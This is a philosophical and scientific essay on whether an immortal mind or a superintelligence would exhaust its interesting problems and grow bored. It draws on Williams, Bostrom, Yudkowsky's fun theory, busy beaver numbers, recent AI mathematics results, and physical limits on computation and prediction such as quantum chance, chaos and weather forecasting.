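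Samuel Scheffler agrees with Williams that immortality would be undesirable, but for a different reason. He thinks people value things as they do because time is short and loss is possible, so that choosing one career means giving up others and courage means risking something. He also objects that Williams's examples are not really about immortality, since EM can die whenever she stops taking the elixir, as she eventually does. John Danaher discusses this objection in an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

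### Feeling bored and living a boring life

So far, tedium has meant something that the immortal person notices. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" in which technology can provide everything people now have to work for and can change human nature itself. Anyone there who felt bored could have the feeling removed. Bostrom therefore distinguishes feeling bored from living an objectively boring life, which contains little of interest however it feels to the person living it. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the problem as the possibility that people might feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were objectively wrong.

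Someone can live a boring life without feeling bored. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* opens with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software that he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Before woodwork, he was passionate about higher mathematics and proved several important results in group theory. Peer isn't bored, but most readers would probably call the table-leg period of his life boring. *God Mode is Boring* has a starker example, in which a hundred thousand monks meditate in the highest bliss and nothing ever happens to them. Conversely, someone can be bored during events that aren't boring, as a soldier may be while waiting for a battle that historians will write about for centuries.

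Bostrom compares reading Shakespeare with drinking tea. A reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare's works after a few decades of study, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. The tea example supports Fischer, since the enjoyment comes back. But a life full of such enjoyment could still be short of interest.

Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence and decline over the following decades, because the most important discoveries may have been made by then. Yet he compares a civilisation that could develop no further to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns although its rules and limits are fixed. Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book, observes that it tries out ideas and hedges on several important questions instead of defending one thesis.

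The word "objective" also needs some defence. Bostrom suggests that people who ran out of art could alter their standards of interest slightly to appreciate finer differences. If that is allowed, Peer could presumably adopt standards by which every table leg is fascinating. Williams would have said that Peer was missing something, since he thought a failure to be bored could show that a person was not noticing or reflecting enough. That may be a good criticism, but it gives Peer no motive to stop unless he cares about what he is missing, and the same is true of a superintelligence.

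### The same argument about a machine

*Eternal Existence and Eternal Boredom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses immortal humans and immortal AI together. It predicts that an AI that existed forever might examine every variation of its tasks and then stagnate, in something like human despair. The essay first assumes that the AI has subjective experience, but soon afterwards requires only self-awareness. A program can be self-aware, in the sense of keeping an accurate record of its own abilities and plans, without having subjective experience.

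Most of the essay's argument concerns people, who rely on deadlines, milestones and the knowledge of death to give their lives urgency. One reader replied that other things can create urgency too. The reader had lived in a motor home for three years, staying one to three weeks in each place, and felt urgency without thinking about death, because the season for an activity might be over by the next visit. A machine that never expected to die might not have motives that depend on death, although one trained on human writing could have acquired them.

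A superintelligence with near-perfect memory would lose the pleasures that people recover by forgetting. A person can enjoy a detective novel as a mystery again after twenty years, but the superintelligence would always remember the solution. It could delete its memory of the novel if it wanted the surprise enough to give up the knowledge. It would keep any pleasures that depend on a recurring need, as the pleasure of drinking tea depends on thirst, because better memory doesn't stop the need from returning.

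The premise of a fixed character holds up less well. A mountaineer can't just decide to love porcelain, but a machine that can edit its own desires could do something very similar. The argument would then depend on Williams's final step, which might be a bigger problem for a machine than for a person. A machine that wants titanium cubes has a good reason not to turn itself into one that wants porcelain, since there would then be fewer cubes. But if repetition made it uncomfortable, it could remove the discomfort and keep pursuing cubes, which would avoid both tedium and becoming a different kind of agent.

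That solution is available only if the machine doesn't value variety for its own sake. The lever-puller that gave up points for a change of lever would count losing its taste for variety as a loss, as many people would. *Against Against Boredom* objects on moral grounds to a future in which people edit boredom out of their lives. A machine with the same values might choose to keep its boredom and look for new things to do.

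If the machine has no experience, it cannot suffer the tedium that made EM's life intolerable. It could still have functional boredom, which might move it from one task to another or, if somebody designed it badly, switch it off. The cube-maker has neither kind of boredom. It has a fixed character and a single desire that no number of cubes satisfies, which gives it a reason to continue. Williams was writing about humans, so the cube-maker does not refute him, but it shows that his argument cannot cover every possible mind.

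Someone who finds life tedious also doesn't have to end it. The reader with the motor home pointed out that wanting to be able to live forever is different from wanting to be forced to, and suggested that people who had run out of meaning could enter stasis in case somebody else found something they had missed. This would be far easier for software. A bored superintelligence could save a copy of itself, leave instructions to restart it if anything new turned up, and shut down. It would not be bored while it waited, even if the wait lasted a thousand years.

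## Whether the supply of problems can run out

Shutting down to wait for a new problem makes sense only if one could still appear, and the exhaustion premise says that eventually none will. Harris defended the premise by imagining a machine that understood the scientific nature of reality, but a mind can also work on practical problems, such as how to cure a disease, on mathematics, and on problems it invents for itself. It might solve every practical problem and learn all the basic laws of physics and still have mathematics and invented problems to work on. Chance may add further problems, but the premise is doubtful even without it.

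### Practical problems and the laws of physics

Practical problems are the easiest to imagine running out. Doctors eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and nobody has had to work out how to eradicate it since. A superintelligence might do the same to every other disease. It might also have few needs of its own. Once it could reliably get power, replace worn parts and protect itself from damage, it would have only upkeep left, which would hardly be a problem to solve. How many practical problems remain depends on its goal. A machine built to cure malaria could finish, but one built to make titanium cubes would always need more titanium and might have to work out how to fetch it from another star.

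Physicists might also run out of basic laws to discover, if those laws amount to a short list of equations that somebody could complete. In Horgan's *Freeman Dyson's Solution to the Problem of Evil*, based on a 1993 interview, Dyson argued that minds must have something to think about and that science must therefore be endless. When Horgan asked whether it really was, Dyson answered "I hope so!" and admitted that his vision reflected wishful thinking. He also allowed that people who predict the end of physics may be right in the long run, though he expected something else to begin where physics ended.

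Dyson's one argument that did not rest on hope was based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, with proofs that a machine could check, leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor disprovable. Dyson thought something similar might hold for physics, because the laws of physics are mathematical. (He told Horgan that mathematics is "inconsistent", but he presumably meant incomplete.) However, the theorem does not support an endless supply of laws, because even a complete list of rules can have consequences that nobody ever finishes working out. A physicist with the final equations would be like a child who has just learned how chess pieces move. Harris's machine could understand the scientific nature of reality in this sense without having worked out the best way to fold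 a protein.

Chess has a finite number of legal positions, so a large enough computer could in principle settle them all. Live Science contrasts chess and Go, which are large but finite, with mathematics, where the range, depth and variety of problems are unlimited.

Even with infinitely many problems, the exhaustion premise is false only if there will always be some that the machine's existing methods do not make easy. A girl who has learned long multiplication will never run out of numbers to multiply, but none of them will challenge her, because the same method works for all of them.

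### Old problems merge and new ones appear

This difficulty is central to fun theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of whether a mind could go on enjoying itself forever. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), an early essay that he later replaced with a longer series, proposes that solving complex, novel problems is one kind of fun that need never run out. Each problem should break down into subproblems, and those into smaller ones, so that there is something to discover at several levels.

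His main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it has to solve some deep problems to work out a method. After that, each new scrambled cube is at best relaxing. To have more real fun, she has to invent another game, such as looking at a cube after a friend has made a few turns and reversing exactly those turns.

A more intelligent mind uses up problems faster because it generalises better. A human who has mastered the ordinary Rubik's Cube might find a four-dimensional version completely new, while a superior mind might see at once that it had already solved it. Yudkowsky accepts that greater intelligence makes a mind tire sooner of any given problem, but he argues that it also brings new problems within reach, and that these outnumber the old ones. For example, humans soon tire of puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, but they can also work on algebra,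 which apes cannot understand.

Whether fun runs out depends on whether a mind's range of understandable problems grows faster than its ability to see different problems as the same. Suppose a mind can understand 1,000 problems and sees them in groups of 100, which gives it ten really different kinds to work on. A cleverer mind that understands 10,000 problems and sees them in groups of 200 has fifty kinds, so it is better off. But if it generalises so well that it sees all 10,000 as one problem, it has only one kind to work on and may soon finish it.

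Yudkowsky thinks that as a mind grows more intelligent, it gains new problems faster than it uses up old ones. He suggests that a steady increase in intelligence makes the space of fun grow exponentially. The number of possible problem descriptions does grow exponentially with their length. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and more than a million strings of twenty. But most strings are gibberish, and a single method may solve any number of the rest. Yudkowsky admits that he lacks the mathematics to prove his claim about comprehensible problems or about fun. He offers the step from apes to humans as evidence, but this is a single case, and humans are the ones judging it.

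Yudkowsky wants to show only that at least one kind of mind could have endless fun, and he assumes that this mind keeps part of the human cognitive architecture. It would need an emotional drive that rewarded progress on subproblems as well as the final answer. If he is right, someone could build a superintelligence that never ran out of fun, but not every superintelligence would necessarily be like this.

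### Infinite information and possibly finite fun

The researchers Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to state the question more exactly. They represent every possible mind as one string of symbols and every possible piece of information as another. Their function fun(mind, information) is true if processing that information would be fun for that mind, and false otherwise. It is true when the mind is able to turn the information into knowledge and at least one of two further conditions holds:

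- The mind has never turned this information into knowledge before, which they call novelty fun.
- The mind enjoys the process of working it out, whether or not the information is new, which they call process fun.

Washing the dishes usually provides neither novelty fun nor process fun. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual method has only novelty fun. Euclid had both kinds when he proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. About two thousand years later, Leonhard Euler found a different proof, but he could have only process fun because he already knew the result.

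The function takes both a mind and a piece of information as inputs because different minds enjoy different things. Many people, for example, have no interest in beetles. An infinite supply of information therefore does not guarantee infinite fun. A particular mind might enjoy a thousand pieces of information and none of the rest, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers but only one even prime. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say of an infinite fun space, "This we cannot prove." They observe that people today can enjoy far more things than people in the Stone Age could, and they expect the trend to continue.

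Ziesche and Yampolskiy's formula counts any information as fun if the mind can understand it and has not met it before, which would include every page of an unfamiliar telephone directory. By that definition, a mind that could understand infinitely many strings would have infinite fun. They clearly don't believe this, since they say that many novelties bore people. The formula lacks a test for which novelties are interesting, and they leave that to future research.

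They also discuss the worry that extremely intelligent minds would find every challenge too easy. They reply that even if such minds ran out of process fun, novelty fun would remain, because routine methods can still turn up new information. This may be a good answer to someone who fears a dull future, but it almost concedes the premise that challenges can run out. A machine that catalogued beetles forever without difficulty would keep learning but have no challenges. The premise is false only if some problems stay hard however intelligent the machine becomes.

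### The busy beaver

Mathematicians have proved that there are problems no single method can solve. The clearest examples come from Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules says what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever.

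The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 can take before stopping, if it starts on a tape full of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. By 1990, two researchers had found a five-state machine that runs for exactly that long (Mill, 2024, *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870*). It took until 2024 for an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge to prove that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops.

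Nobody knows the value of BB(6). According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers had shown by 2022 that it is too large to write out in ordinary decimal notation, even with a digit on every atom in the cosmos. In June 2025, an anonymous contributor raised the lower bound, then raised it again nine days later. The second bound is 2↑↑↑5, in a notation for enormous numbers. It equals a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, and the number of levels in that tower is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

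The size of BB(6) is only part of the difficulty. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, nobody can find the number without first determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024, ever stops. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8, with each number one and a half times the last, rounded down when necessary: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, ... Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has been able to prove it.

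No program can calculate BB(n) for every n. If one could, it could also predict whether any given machine stops. The program would run an n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and a machine still running after that would never stop. Turing proved that such a predictor is impossible. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that gets the prediction about itself and does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. Problems that no single program can solve in every case are called undecidable.

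Turing's result implies a version of Gödel's theorem. Suppose a set of axioms proved no falsehoods and could settle whether any given Turing machine stops. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found the one that settled the question for that machine, which would make the program the predictor Turing showed to be impossible. So any set of axioms that proves no falsehoods must leave the question unsettled for some machines. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports a machine with 372 states that runs forever, although Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that it does. Another machine, with 493 states, also runs forever, although a much stronger system based on set theory cannot prove it.

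Much smaller machines may have this property. When the record for set theory was 745 states, a commenter on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* guessed that the real threshold was about ten states. This is only a guess, but people designed the record machines to have the property, and it would be surprising if the smallest machine that has it were one of those.

### Hard problems and unsolvable ones

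The existence of problems beyond any mind does not guarantee that a superintelligence will always have challenges, because an unsolvable problem is not in itself a challenge. If a machine's axioms cannot settle a question, no skill or effort will help it find a proof from those axioms, just as no skill helps anyone guess a fair coin toss. The machine could adopt stronger axioms, which is how mathematicians know that the 372-state machine never stops. But it would then have to decide which new axioms to trust, and the old ones cannot prove the answer.

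An unsolved problem can still be worth working on for what it leads to. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered that if you list the nth powers and keep taking the differences between neighbours, the differences eventually all become the same. When his teachers later covered such differences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. An unprovable statement might similarly lead a superintelligence to useful discoveries, but the challenge would then come from the solvable problems it met on the way.

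Busy beaver numbers do not by themselves supply an endless series of solvable problems. An AI that never changed its axioms could prove only finitely many of the values, because beyond some number of states there is always a Turing machine whose halting those axioms can neither prove nor disprove. The AI could still improve its lower bounds for the remaining values, but it could not prove any of them exactly.

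Theorems that can be proved from the axioms are a better source of challenges. If a program could calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. For axioms like those of arithmetic, this is impossible for the same reason that Turing's predictor is. So whatever method a program uses to calculate the limit, some fairly short statements have proofs, but only ones longer than that limit. However good a machine's methods are, some theorems will always be provable in principle but not easy to prove with those methods. With enough time and memory the machine could prove any one of them, and better ideas would let it do so sooner.

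This is a stronger reply to the exhaustion premise than fun theory, because it is proved and does not depend on what happened when apes became humans. For a machine with unlimited time and memory, the premise is false. But the result doesn't guarantee that the remaining theorems are worth proving. Some may have proofs that are just enormous calculations, which a machine could complete only by working through every step. A defender of the boredom argument can still say that the interesting theorems run out, leaving only tedious ones.

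### Whether good problems are already running short

Recent events in mathematics give this version of the argument some support. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they might become scarce. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a letter about AI companies' rush to solve famous problems. The letter warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

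Test results show how quickly a stock of problems can shrink. In September 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, meaning the best models had more or less finished it. The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, but Epoch had meanwhile made a harder test out of questions nobody had answered. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and from the 652 still open, he picked 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting.

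Most of the FrontierMath Erdős problems went unsolved in the first official runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts.

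Part of the difficulty was that the models had to write each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the idea behind it. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved in about two months. He had welcomed this kind of progress on the wider collection, hoping that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If that core is now shrinking too, somebody will have to find new problems.

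Solving a problem can also create new ones. In November 2026, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had released the proof as 17 million lines of code. But according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, there was still no human-readable explanation, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast certain algorithms can be. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company said that this "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers could perform the tasks involved.

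How much is left therefore depends partly on what a mind wants from mathematics. Gowers describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems to those who mainly want to understand things. A machine that cared only whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true would have finished with it in November, but a machine that wanted to understand it would only have begun.

Tao's mining comparison assumes that machines use up good problems faster than anyone finds new ones. At present, finding them seems to be the harder part for AI. In Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt argues that current models still struggle to identify the right questions. In Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences says that neural networks only solve problems humans have set and have not yet shown that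 they can formulate scientific problems themselves. Some developers hope to change this. An interview in Turing Post describes a plan for one model to propose interesting conjectures and another to try to prove them. The first would use the second's successes and failures to set harder problems.

A machine that could solve any problem but could not pose good ones might run out and have to wait for people to pose more. It would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however, because human mathematicians are good at posing problems, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it.

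### Problems that an agent invents

A superintelligence could also invent problems that don't involve discovering anything. People invented chess, and a machine that had solved it completely could play on a larger board or change how the pieces move. If it beat everyone else, it could play against a copy of itself that improved whenever it did. As long as the machine can write new rules, it need not run out of hard games.

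Whether inventing new games would help a superintelligent AI depends on its final goals. A machine that valued difficulty for its own sake, like a chess enthusiast, would mind most about running out of challenges, but it is also the least likely to run out because it could keep inventing them. A machine that wanted to discover important truths might find invented games pointless, and one that wanted titanium cubes would have no reason to play them.

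### The limits of a finite machine

All of this assumes that the machine can run indefinitely and keep adding memory. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a real computer has finite memory, which limits how many different things it can ever do.

A machine with N bits of memory can be in at most 2^N states, if N counts everything in the machine that can vary. A three-bit machine has eight, from 000 to 111. Suppose this machine is closed, so that nothing comes in from outside, and deterministic, so that each state fixes the next. Within eight steps, it must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to one, it will repeat the same loop forever. The same is true for any N, so a closed, deterministic machine with finite memory cannot have endless new thoughts, even though mathematics has endless new problems.

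The loop can be extremely long. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states. At a billion billion states per second, it could run for more than 10^64 years before it had to repeat one. A modern phone has billions of times as much memory.

The repetition also seems unlikely to bore the machine. When it returns to an earlier state, its memory also returns to what it was then. It cannot remember having been there before, because that memory would make its state different. If it wasn't bored the first time, it will not be bored when the state repeats.

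A machine can escape the loop by taking in information from outside or by adding memory. Dyson's vision of the future requires both. Horgan quotes him as insisting that there will always be new information coming in and "a constantly expanding domain of life, consciousness and memory". But expansion takes matter and energy, so whether it can continue forever depends on what happens to the universe.

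In his 1979 paper "Time Without End", Dyson argued that life could last virtually forever in an endlessly expanding universe, because it could use less and less energy for each step of thinking as the universe cools. If the first step uses one unit of energy, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, a mind can take infinitely many steps and never use more than two units altogether. The actual scheme is more complicated and includes long periods of hibernation, but it also relies on an infinite series with a finite total.

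In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that this limits all future computing. If the acceleration continues, it will carry most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature slightly above absolute zero, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Dyson's sum then no longer works, because the energy used per step can't keep shrinking. If every step uses at least a hundredth of a unit of energy, two units allow at most two hundred steps. A machine could save energy by never erasing anything, but it would eventually fill its memory.

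At 94, Dyson wrote to Horgan, conceding that his 1979 paper was obsolete because the acceleration of the universe's expansion "makes a big difference to the future of life and intelligence". He preferred not to speculate further until the evidence was clearer.

If Krauss and Starkman are right, no mind can keep finding new things forever. But this gives little support to the boredom argument, which assumes a machine that still has time and energy but nothing left to do with them. Krauss and Starkman estimate that about 10^120 bits of processing are possible in total. There are more possible strings of 400 bits than that, and 400 bits is enough for only about fifty typed characters. Most of those strings are nonsense, and a good method could deal with many of the meaningful ones together, so the machine might still run out of problems that interested it. But it would run out of energy before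 it ran out of mathematics.

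## How much of nature no mind can predict

Mathematics might occupy a superintelligence for as long as its energy lasted, but people who give the unpredictability reply appeal to nature. They first claim that no mind, however intelligent, can predict certain natural events. By contrast, in 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Philosophers call it Laplace's demon.

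There are four reasons to doubt that anything could do what the demon does. Quantum events seem to happen by chance. In chaotic systems, tiny errors of measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. Some processes may be impossible to predict without working through every step. And a predictor that is part of the world sometimes has to predict itself. Each reason has its own assumptions, and a superintelligence could get round some of them more easily than others.

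### Quantum chance

Half the atoms in a sample of iodine-131 decay within about eight days, but nobody can predict which ones. Quantum theory gives only the odds for each atom, which are fifty-fifty over that time. The total for a large sample is much easier to predict. Out of a million atoms, about 500,000 will be left after eight days, and the actual number will be within 1,000 of that about 95 per cent of the time.

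Colbeck and Renner argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2010) that no extension of quantum theory can give more information about future measurements than the theory already does. If they are right, a more complete theory would not pick out the atoms either. Their argument assumes that experimenters can freely choose what to measure, meaning that the choice is independent of anything it could not itself have influenced.

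Other physicists dispute the proof. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that it misuses the idea of free choice. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, thinks they have identified the wrong flaw. Lin accepts the proof for outcomes that are as uncertain as possible, such as a fifty-fifty result, but argues that its extension to other outcomes assumes what it is supposed to prove. If Lin is right, then when quantum theory gives one result a 90 per cent chance, a better theory could in principle predict the outcome more accurately. Nobody has found such a theory, and Lin's paper is a preprint.

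Fankhauser (2023), in *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty*, derives a similar limit in a different way. Alice and Bob, who are far apart, each measure one of a pair of entangled particles, so their results are correlated. A third person, Maggie, has a magic box that predicts Alice's results better than quantum theory does. Fankhauser proves that if Maggie could reliably tell Alice what the box showed, Alice and Bob could send each other signals faster than light.

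The proof leaves two loopholes. Alice's and Bob's choices of what to measure might be correlated with the box in advance. Or Maggie might be unable to share her advantage, because any attempt to report it would disturb her record. So Fankhauser does not quite rule out a superintelligence that foresees quantum events but can never reliably tell anyone. But nobody knows how to build the box, and Maggie could not properly test a prediction she couldn't share.

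The limit would hold even in a universe without randomness. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion, so nothing happens by chance. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (2003), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that such a universe would still look random to observers inside it, because they could not learn enough about the positions to predict more accurately than the usual quantum probabilities allow. Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian Mechanics is Not Deterministic*, goes further and argues that the theory needs an outside source of randomness to explain why long runs of results have no pattern.

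The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic too. In this interpretation, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe. A physicist about to make a fifty-fifty measurement can therefore be certain that both results will occur, but this does not help her guess which one she is about to see.

### The price of a longer forecast

Chaos limits prediction even if every event has a definite cause. When the error in a forecast doubles every T days, the forecast remains useful for

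T × log₂(tolerated error / initial error) days.

The logarithm is the number of times the starting error must double to reach the largest tolerable error. Suppose errors in temperature double every day, and a forecaster starts with an error of a hundredth of a degree and can tolerate an error of five degrees. The error can grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings, so her forecast is good for nine days. Making her measurements a thousand times better adds only about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, so her forecast would be good for 19 days. Another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 29 days.

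*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple chaotic rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. The numbers stand for an object's position in metres, with one step per second. If the starting position is wrong by an ångström, roughly the size of an atom, the forecast is useful for 49 seconds. Measuring the position a million times more precisely extends that to 74 seconds. Even reducing the error to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres and probably the smallest distance anyone could ever measure, would only about triple the original 49 seconds.

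A mind that could measure ever more finely could forecast a chaotic system as far ahead as it liked, so chaos sets a final limit on prediction only if something stops the measurements from improving. Quantum uncertainty does, which is why AI Impacts combined the two in its case against omniscience.

In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) looked for systems whose motion could not be retraced even with positions accurate to the Planck length. They simulated three equal masses falling towards each other from rest, using 1,212 different starting arrangements, until one mass escaped. Then they ran each simulation backwards. If the calculation had been accurate enough, the masses returned to where they began. At roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the simulations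 failed this test, and increasing the accuracy reduced that share only slowly.

Boekholt and colleagues applied the trend to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec (three light years) from the others. Predicting the motion of up to 5 per cent of such trios would require knowing their starting positions more precisely than the Planck length, so the researchers call these trios fundamentally unpredictable. The figure covers only trios with no overall rotation and is based on Newton's theory of gravity, so it is weak evidence about black holes in general.

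Even in this extreme case, a lot remains predictable. The least and most accurate simulations often disagreed about an individual trio, but their overall spreads of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable. A follow-up, *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024), found regions within the chaos where a tiny change in the starting position makes no difference to the outcome. These regions persisted even in simulations with starting positions only a 320th of a Planck length apart. A superintelligence might therefore know which trios it could forecast.

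Chaos can also be too slow to matter, as it is for predicting where Mars will be next century. Boekholt and colleagues mention that small errors in calculations of the solar system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years. At that rate, errors double about every 3.5 million years, and measurements a thousand times better would extend a forecast by some 35 million years.

### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

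In the examples above, every thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suspected that for the atmosphere, each improvement would extend it by less and less. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that no observation could distinguish some fluids that obey deterministic laws from fluids that do not. He reasoned that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, then spread to larger scales, from gusts to storms to whole weather systems.

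Suppose an error in weather patterns 500 km across takes four days to spoil the forecast for patterns of 1,000 km, and each time the scale halves, so does the time an error takes to spread to patterns twice as large. A forecaster who starts with errors only at 500 km and below can then predict the 1,000 km patterns for four days. Confining the errors to 250 km and below gives her six days, 125 km gives her seven, and 62.5 km gives her seven and a half, but she never reaches eight however finely she measures. In real air the series stops at eddies about a millimetre across, because viscosity smooths out anything smaller, but even a superintelligence would struggle to put a sensor in every cubic millimetre of the atmosphere.

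Meteorologists disagree about how well this describes the real atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz based his model on an equation for two-dimensional flow. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that in two dimensions the interaction of many motions can make the largest ones more predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large-scale starting conditions may often limit a forecast more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but does not specify how quickly it happens.

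The usual estimate for the limit of weather prediction is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They also cite later physics-based studies that put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Their own result is more surprising. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather, to run forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 of the cases, which they tuned over longer periods, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns kept some skill for 33 days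 and were useful in practice for 27.5.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method depends on knowing the outcome. The tuned starting conditions may also partly correct for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put them into another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They have shown that some input makes GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, but not that perfect measurements of the real atmosphere would do the same.

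Another reason for caution is that models like these do not show the very fast growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and all of them had trouble reproducing it. Vonich and Hakim think this may not be a fault, because small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather.

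In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. The training data for such models leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather but not how quickly errors in those motions grow. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, six, three or one hour at a time. As the steps became shorter, small errors grew in a way closer to that seen in physics-based models, and the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

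Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time steps predicted the slow ones about seven times worse than a network trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow ones. An agent predicting large-scale weather may therefore do better by ignoring the details.

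Day-to-day weather can probably be predicted at most two weeks to a month ahead, depending on the scale and on which account of small eddies is right. Even if the limit is a month, a superintelligence could not predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon ten years from now.

### Processes with no shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If each cell copies the one on its left, the pattern moves one place to the right at every step, so anyone can say at once what it will look like after a million steps. Other rules produce patterns so tangled that nobody knows a quicker way to find the result than to carry out all million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no quicker way exists. He suggested that such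 processes are why people find complex systems in nature so hard to understand.

No one has proved this suggestion about nature. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop, but this does not show that there is no shortcut to predicting a particular storm or protein. A process without a shortcut can also be perfectly predictable. A computer that simulates each step a thousand times faster than it happens in nature can predict a year of the process in under nine hours. Irreducibility is a serious obstacle only if the process is too large or too fast to simulate.

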